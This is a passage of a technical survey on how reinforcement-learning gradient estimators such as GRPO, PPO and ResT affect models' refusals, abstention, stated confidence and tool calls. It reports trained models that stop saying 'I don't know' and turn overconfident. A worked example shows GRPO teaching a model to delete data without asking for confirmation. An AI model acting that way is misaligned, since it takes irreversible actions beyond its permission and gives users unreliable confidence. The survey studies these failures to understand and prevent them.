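Later papers confirm displacement more clearly than its effect on refusals. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that gradients from one pair affect related responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a cause of displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reduces displacement by changing the loss, and tests the change on response probabilities and standard benchmarks. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats the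 refusal example but credits it to Razin and colleagues. DPO doesn't always reduce refusals. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues used it on Qwen3-8B, harmful replies on HarmBench fell from 35.1 to 31.9 percent. The outcome probably depends on how different the responses in each pair are.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Abstaining means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or doesn't exist. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models on competition math problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, the models abstained much less often on unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the abstention rate on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30 to 8 percent.

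The reward alone is enough to explain this. All the problems in the standard training set had answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even an exact gradient would push the model toward guessing, as in the earlier example of right-or-wrong grading. PPO also doesn't divide by the spread of a group's rewards, so this division can't be the cause.

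Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. These are the rates of abstention on the unanswerable word problems:

| Model | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

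Both columns used the same training algorithm, so the comparison varies the problems and rewards rather than the gradient estimator. It shows that changing the problems and rewards can take a model from almost never abstaining to abstaining most of the time, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from PPO's bias.

The three larger models must have learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, because a general tendency to abstain can't explain their improvement when only 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable. If a model abstained equally often on both kinds and solved half of the answerable problems it attempted, training would make it abstain more often only if more than a third of the problems were unanswerable. With 10 percent, it would abstain less often. The larger models' accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by only a few points. The smallest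 model needed 30 percent of the problems to be unanswerable before it improved. It may have been unable to tell the two kinds apart, or it may have sampled "I don't know" too rarely to learn from it.

Training on math problems also raised abstention on unanswerable factual questions, from 1 to 94 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But the test contained no answerable factual questions, so a model that abstained on every factual question would have scored higher.

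### Stated probabilities

The closest thing to a controlled test of estimator bias is an experiment on stated confidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability that an event would happen. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so any systematic error must come from the training method or the model's limits.

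They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division by spread, RLOO and PPO, with PPO's critic used only as a baseline. Their first task had 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The "language model" was a table that chose one of 99 tokens, one for each whole percentage from 1 to 99, so it could always come within one percentage point of the true probability.

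For the second task, they trained Qwen3-4B on data from a real biology experiment. The model had to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. None of the methods divided by length in these runs, so the two versions of GRPO differed in only one term. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

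| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without spread division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

In the simulation, ordinary GRPO pushed the stated confidence to 99 percent for every category whose true probability was above 50 percent and to 1 percent for every category below it. Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on which side of 50 percent a prediction falls. The predictions also became slightly worse at ranking likely events above unlikely ones.

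Clipping had no visible effect in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, which used either one or ten updates per batch and clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.001. GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 in every setting, while the other methods' errors stayed below 0.01.

The error comes from grading every prediction in a group against the same outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70 percent and a group contains the predictions 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71:

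| Prediction | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average with division | Average without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | −1.23 | +1.22 | −0.49 | −0.0001 |
| 0.70 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.0002 |
| 0.71 | +1.22 | −1.23 | +0.49 | −0.0001 |

Without the division, being slightly too confident gains a little when the event happens and loses more when it doesn't. The two effects balance on average at the true probability. The division scales the gain and the loss to the same size, so only the more common outcome matters. Since the event happens 70 percent of the time, the higher prediction has a positive average advantage. The same is true of 0.81 in a group around 0.80, and so on up to 0.99.

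Larger batches, longer training or a different learning rate would not correct this. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same division mostly changes how much weight each prompt gets, but here it changes the best prediction for a single prompt, even in a model with no shared parameters.

Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages for a second reward, based on the squared error of the prediction, and found the same pattern. *AlphaBet* also found that the division distorts a forecasting model's probabilities. One weakness of the gene experiment is that Bereket and Leskovec used GRPO at the training step with the best validation reward for the other three methods, although GRPO's own validation reward had begun to fall early. An earlier version of the GRPO model might have been better calibrated, but the simulation shows that further training leads to poor calibration.

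Overconfidence could lead a system to answer when it should abstain. Suppose the software abstains whenever the model's stated confidence is below 80 percent. It would abstain on a forecast with a true probability of 70 percent if the model were calibrated, but the GRPO-trained model would state 99 percent, so the software would answer. The problem should be much weaker when a model rates its own answers, because each response then contains a different answer. A large group usually includes both right and wrong answers, and a single divisor scales them all equally.

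### Comparing estimators on refusals

None of these studies changes a single term of the estimator and then counts refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of GRPO and three variants that address groups with little or no difference in reward. All four methods trained Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
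| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| GDPO | 28.7% | 1.6% |
| NGRPO | 27.1% | 2.4% |
| MDP-GRPO | 28.6% | 2.4% |

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so each variant differs from GRPO by one prompt. Any effect of the changes to the advantages on refusals was too small for this test to detect.

Another result from the same paper, however, seems to show that estimator bias can have a large effect on refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a filter that drops the two responses in each group of eight whose advantages differ least. With the filter alone, the model refused 10.2 percent of the harmless prompts, compared with 2 percent under plain GRPO, and its average safety error was 5.2 percent instead of 15.5. The filter biases the gradient because it selects responses by their rewards, so this bias could explain the difference in refusals.

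There are reasons to doubt it. The paper doesn't present the two runs as a matched pair. The dropped responses also usually contribute little to the update, so such a large effect would be surprising. If safety error in the table of the filter's results is the same four-test average that the paper uses elsewhere, one of the table's figures is impossible. One row lists a safety error of 2.36 percent and an over-refusal error of 14.4 percent. Over-refusal is one of the four tests, so the average would be 3.6 percent even if the other three errors were zero.

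*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) compared GRPO with DAPO for training a safety classifier, which labels requests as harmful or safe but doesn't answer them. GRPO scored 0.836 and DAPO at most 0.824, where 1 is perfect. DAPO discarded so many groups with identical rewards that the run reached its generation limit and stopped early, so the small difference may reflect the shorter training.

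A direct test would be to train a model on harmful and harmless requests using the two versions of GRPO that Bereket and Leskovec compared, with and without the division by spread. Each version would need several seeds and learning rates, and refusals would need to be counted separately for harmful and harmless requests.

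## Deciding to call a tool

A model's decision to call a tool, like its decision to refuse, can depend on a single token. But an outside program then runs the call, and a task may need several calls before anyone can grade the result. In many training runs, models have stopped calling tools or started writing calls that the software can't read. A biased gradient could cause either failure, but most of the evidence points to the reward, the starting model or the difficulty of working out which step led to the reward.

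### The parts of a tool call

In Qwen models, a tool call begins with an opening tag. Next come the tool's name and its arguments, such as a search query, followed by a closing tag and a marker that ends the model's turn.

Once the software has run the tool, a response with one call has three parts: the model's text up to the end of the call (y₁), the tool's output (o) and the model's text after it (y₂). The probability of the whole response is

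π(y₁) × P(o | y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁, o).

The middle factor describes the tool and doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the log-probability is

∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | y₁, o).

Trainers usually exclude the tool's output from the update, and the formula shows that this adds no bias. Including the output would train the model to write search results itself.

Score-function methods need only these two terms and a reward. Straight-through estimators and relaxations also need the reward's slope, which most real tools don't provide. Changing one letter of a search query may produce the same results or completely different ones, and a missing bracket may produce an error message. A trainer could replace the tool with a smooth imitation, as DreamerV2 replaces a game with a world model, but the gradient would then depend on the imitation's slopes.

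### One reward for many steps

Suppose a model searches before answering half the time. It is right 60 percent of the time when it searches and 40 percent when it doesn't, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The exact gradient for the decision to search is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. With a baseline of 0.5, each sampled response gives an estimate of either +0.25 or −0.25. The sign is wrong when the model searches and fails, or skips the search and answers correctly, which happens 40 percent of the time. The sum of the estimates has the wrong sign 17 percent of the time over eight responses and about 2 percent over a hundred.

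Giving every token the same reward adds noise but no bias. A comma that has no effect on the answer becomes more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, and these changes cancel on average. Credit assignment is the task of working out which steps deserve the reward.

Longer tasks make credit assignment harder. If a task needs five correct calls and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, only 33 percent of responses succeed. The failed responses still contain 3.5 correct calls on average, and the update penalizes those calls too. Correct calls still become more likely on average, because a correct call leads to success 41 percent of the time and a wrong one never does.

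In *PORTool*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduce the noise by comparing alternatives at the same point in a task. Their method samples a tree of responses, several of which share their first steps before branching. Each step's advantage combines the usual comparison of whole responses with a comparison of the options at its branch. They trained models on about 3,000 real questions to a virtual assistant, with 21 tools for weather, maps, calculations and similar tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 46.1 percent of test questions correctly after GRPO, 47.6 percent after GRPO with an added reward for well-formed calls, and 52.0 percent after PORTool.

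When Wu and colleagues kept the tree but removed the branch comparisons, the reward during training was much lower, so sampling in a tree does not explain the gain by itself. The branch comparisons also include a reward for well-formed calls and a preference for fewer steps. But adding the reward for well-formed calls to GRPO helped only a little, which suggests that most of the gain came from finer credit assignment.

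PORTool's branch comparison is also biased, because it can favor guessing over admitting that the model can't answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and being unable to answer earns 0. If the best outcomes of the options at a branch differ, the method scores each option by its best outcome instead of its average. Suppose one option leads to one correct and three wrong answers, while the other always leads the model to report that it can't answer. The averages are −0.5 and 0, but the best outcomes are 1 and 0, so the comparison favors the first option. Sampling more responses at the branch worsens the bias by making a lucky success more likely. The comparison of whole responses has the opposite effect and may limit the bias.

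### When an update discourages a necessary step

Wu and colleagues also prove that a GRPO update can make a step less likely even if no response can succeed without it. Let p be the probability that a response includes the step, and q the probability that a response with the step is correct. Let L_c, L_w and L₀ be the averages of 1/length for correct responses, wrong responses with the step, and responses without it. The average update lowers p if

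(1 − pq) L_c < p [(1 − q) L_w − L₀].

The effect requires GRPO's division by length as well as giving every step in a response the same credit, though they present it as a consequence of the equal credit. If the three L's are equal, they cancel, and the condition becomes 1 − pq < −pq, or 1 < 0, which is never true.

The condition holds in this example, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. The last two columns show how much each kind of response adds to the average update for the step, scaled so that a 600-token response has the same weight in both.

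| Response | Share | Tokens | Advantage | Without length division | With length division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the step, correct | 20% | 600 | +2 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Takes the step, wrong | 30% | 100 | −0.5 | −0.075 | −0.45 |
| Skips the step, wrong | 50% | 600 | −0.5 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Total | | | | +0.25 | −0.125 |

The theorem doesn't depend on small samples either, because it describes the average update with the exact mean and spread of the rewards. In fact, without length division, no single group could lower the step's probability. If m of G responses take the step and k of them succeed, the update with a group-mean baseline is proportional to

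k(1 − k/G) − (m − k)(k/G) = k(G − m)/G,

which is never negative. Dividing by the spread changes its size but not its sign. This assumes, as the theorem does, that a single score controls the step and that the step is strictly necessary. If the step merely helps, as searching did in the earlier example, an unlucky group can push the wrong way, but the average is still right.

The theorem therefore describes a real estimator bias, but it probably doesn't explain why models stop using tools altogether. The condition can hold only if (1 − q)L_w is larger than L₀, so the failed responses that include the step must be shorter than the responses that skip it, but skipping a tool usually makes a response shorter. The theorem fits better when a model that misses the right tool tries several others.

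Wu and colleagues didn't test removing only the length division, but they did test DAPO, which avoids most of this bias. DAPO scored 43.5 percent on the larger model, compared with GRPO's 46.1, and 39.5 percent on a smaller model, compared with GRPO's 39.1. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways, but these results give no sign that length division was lowering GRPO's scores.

### Correct searches in wrong answers

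Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. With GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps in every case. They trace the collapse to likelihood displacement, in which correct responses lose probability, and describe three phases:

1. At first, the reward rises but the probability of correct responses stays about the same.
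2. From about step 60 to step 120, the probability of correct responses falls slowly while the reward continues to rise.
3. After about step 120, the probability falls sharply, the gradients become very large, and the reward drops.

Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed as the model's entropy rose before the collapse, so the rise didn't come from more searching or longer answers.

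The researchers also ran a separate GRPO update on each of 50 training questions, starting from the same model every time. Between steps 120 and 140 of training, this update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions that had both correct and wrong responses. Each update used only the responses to one question, so interference from other questions can't be the reason.

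Deng and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO penalizes the whole response when the answer is wrong, including any good search it began with. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong answers started with a search that found the same documents as a correct answer. The model represents these searches in much the same way as the searches in correct answers, so the penalty can spread to those too. The search results add to the problem because they are unlike the model's own writing. The model gives lower probabilities to the text it writes after them, which makes the gradients larger.

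To test this, they added a penalty for updates that make one of the model's turns less likely in a response with an advantage of zero or more. Without the penalty, a 3-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The model averaged 44.1 percent on seven question-answering tests, compared with 33.6 percent for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse.

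This is good evidence that the loss of probability contributes to collapse, but it doesn't show that the shared searches cause the loss. The penalty limits many harmful changes to the policy, whatever their source. If a group has four correct and four wrong answers, and the correct ones and two of the wrong ones start with the same search, the advantages for that search add up to 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1, so the search should become more likely. Correct responses can still lose probability through shared parameters, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments with DPO, but that doesn't require a biased gradient.

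The most likely causes here are coarse credit assignment and interference between similar responses. Length division can't be responsible, because the loss averages over all the tokens in a group. A comparison with PPO comes closer to testing the estimator. According to Deng and colleagues, PPO is more stable than GRPO in this kind of training. Its critic gives each token its own baseline, which reduces the penalty on text written after an answer has gone wrong. But the critic also changes the noise and adds its own bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. Greater stability also didn't always lead to better models. In published results for the same setup, GRPO's best checkpoints scored about one point higher than PPO on three of the four models, and eight points lower on the fourth.

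### Broken tags

Sometimes the format of the call breaks down first. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks that require several calls. As training went on, pieces of tool tags began to appear in ordinary replies. In the end, one model wrote little more than an opening tag followed by the end-of-turn marker. These are the average scores on the test tasks:

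| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with supervised training on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |

Training damaged the collapsed Qwen2.5 model's use of one call format but left most of its other skills intact, and the model could still use tools through another format. On a second benchmark, it scored 0 percent with the format from its training, while the untrained model scored 31.6 percent. With an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.8 percent, close to the untrained model's 26.0 percent.

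Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a sharp rise in the probability of a few control tokens. That describes the failure well but doesn't explain why the updates favored those tokens. The researchers never varied the estimator, so their results can't show whether bias contributed. The starting model clearly mattered, since supervised training prevented a later collapse in one model but not in the other. The rarity of successes may have mattered too. If 3.5 percent of responses succeed, about 75 percent of groups of eight contain no success.

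In one experiment, *ParaVT* excluded tags and other structural tokens from the gradient. After 11 steps, the model's format score was 0.11, compared with 0.13 under ordinary GRPO. This suggests that excluding the tags from direct updates isn't enough, since tokens share parameters and updates to the rest of the text can still change the tags.

The length of the tag may also affect training. ParaVT compares two versions of Qwen3-VL during reinforcement learning: the original, whose opening tag is a single token, and one retrained to use a tag of several tokens. A tool tag of either kind appeared in 14.4 percent of responses from the single-token version and 7.2 percent from the other. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens a single token more efficiently.

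Familiarity is at least as good an explanation as length. The model had already learned the single-token tag, and the version retrained on the alternative still wrote the old tag in 5.4 percent of responses and the new one in only 1.8 percent. In a simple softmax model, splitting a tag into two tokens doesn't slow learning. Suppose a call earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the tag has a probability of 1 percent. The exact gradient raises the tag's log-probability by 0.0098 per unit of learning rate if the tag is one token, and by 0.0162 if it is two tokens with probabilities of 10 percent each. If the second token is certain once the first appears, the increase is the same as for a single token. Separating length from familiarity would require comparing two tags the model was not trained on, one with a single token and one with several.

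### When the reward doesn't require a tool

A model may also stop calling tools because it can earn the reward without them. ParaVT's tool lets a model look more closely at part of a video. After supervised training, the model made about 2.5 calls per response, but within seven steps of GRPO this fell almost to zero. Every prompt already included up to 64 frames from the whole video, which were often enough to answer the question.

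The researchers then varied the number of frames at random between 4 and 64, so that some questions were hard to answer without the tool. With this change alone, the model averaged 1.36 calls per response over the training run, compared with 0.02 under plain GRPO. The estimator was the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the task and its rewards. The starting model also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL, which is less inclined to use tools, made no calls in 520 steps, and a policy can't learn from the results of calls it never samples.

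How often a model calls a tool during training can be a poor guide to how often it will afterward. With the full ParaVT method, the model averaged only 0.21 calls per response in training, where it sampled tokens at random. In testing, where it always picked the most likely token, it used the tool on nearly every question.

A reward can also discourage tool calls by design. In *ToolSciVer*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether tables and charts support a scientific claim. If any correct response in a group used no tool, a correct response with one call gets about 90 percent of the usual reward, and one with two calls gets about 77 percent. But the answer is always either "supported" or "refuted", so a response without tools can be right by luck. If a fifth of responses skip the tools and half of those guess correctly, 57 percent of groups of eight contain a lucky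 guess, compared with 81 percent of groups of 16. Larger groups therefore lower the average reward for correct responses that call tools, even for the same task and model. This problem comes from the reward design, so an unbiased estimator wouldn't remove it.

### Giving some tokens more weight

*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the estimator directly by weighting the parts of a response differently. It divides the response into format tags, tool names, arguments and reasoning, and at first gives more weight to the parts with low average entropy, where the model is nearly certain of each token. As training proceeds, it shifts weight from the tags to the arguments and reasoning. It also splits each conversation into single steps and compares every call with a reference answer, which avoids most of the problem of assigning credit across steps.

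The initial weights are meant to reduce noise. If the possible tokens have probabilities p_v, the squared length of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the token scores averages 1 − Σ p_v². This average is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99 percent.

The weighted estimate is biased in general, although Lin and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The true gradient is a sum over tokens with equal weights. Doubling the contribution from tags and halving the contribution from reasoning changes that sum. Because the tokens share parameters, the reweighting can change the gradient's direction as well as its length.

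The bias may still be worth accepting. On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 33.0 percent before training, 36.0 percent after GRPO and 40.1 percent after ResT. A second benchmark, API-Bank, helps separate the fixed weights from the gradual shift:

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | ResT with fixed weights | Full ResT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 63.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
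| 4 billion | 65.3% | 67.8% | 68.7% |
| 8 billion | 66.5% | 65.8% | 70.7% |

With fixed weights, ResT did worse than GRPO on two of the three models, so lower noise is probably not the main reason ResT works. Shifting the weights gradually seems to matter more, but the differences may be partly chance. ResT also multiplies all rewards by a factor that shrinks during training. In the written formula, this factor cancels when the method divides by the spread of the rewards, yet removing it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 6.5 points. Unless the code differs from the formula, separate runs can differ that much by chance.

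### Useful calls and safe calls

All of these studies measure whether the model makes valid calls that help it finish the task. They don't measure safety, such as whether a model deletes files without permission or asks before it sends a payment. A model that writes a correct command to delete a folder may still be wrong to run it. Most of the tools in these studies only look things up, so a mistaken call does no lasting harm. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the gradient estimator and measure whether a model takes irreversible actions or asks first.

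The nearest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' tests. In one, the user leaves out information that a tool needs, and the model should notice this instead of making something up:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | GRPO | ResT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.5% | 27.0% | 33.0% |
| 8 billion | 31.5% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| 14 billion | 33.5% | 26.5% | 36.5% |

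GRPO made the three larger models worse at deciding when not to call a tool, although it made two of them better at ordinary tasks. ResT mostly avoided this decline, which suggests that token weights can affect whether a model refrains from calling a tool. But ResT also did better than GRPO on ordinary tasks, so its advantage here may just be part of a general improvement.

Another of their tests checks whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none is suitable. A Llama model scored 90 percent after supervised training followed by GRPO, up from 66 percent before any training. But it called a suitable tool only 11 percent of the time, so it had mostly stopped calling tools. A safety test would need to measure both unnecessary caution and harmful calls.

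An invented example shows why the estimator could matter for irreversible actions. Suppose a model asks for confirmation half the time and otherwise acts immediately. Asking earns a reward of 0.9 because it takes longer. Acting immediately earns 1 in 99 percent of cases, but destroys data and earns −100 in the rest. Asking is better by 0.91 on average, so the exact gradient for asking is 0.25 × 0.91 = +0.23. But when GRPO uses groups of eight and divides by the spread of rewards in each group, the average update for asking is about −0.44, and the model learns to act without asking.

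About 96 percent of groups contain no disaster. In those groups, the division turns the small advantage of acting immediately into a full-sized one. When a disaster occurs, its advantage is about −√7, or −2.65, and it would be the same if the loss were a million instead of 100. Larger batches would not correct this. Without the division, the average update favors asking. But a batch of ten groups would still have a 67 percent chance of containing no disaster, and such a batch would push the model toward acting immediately.
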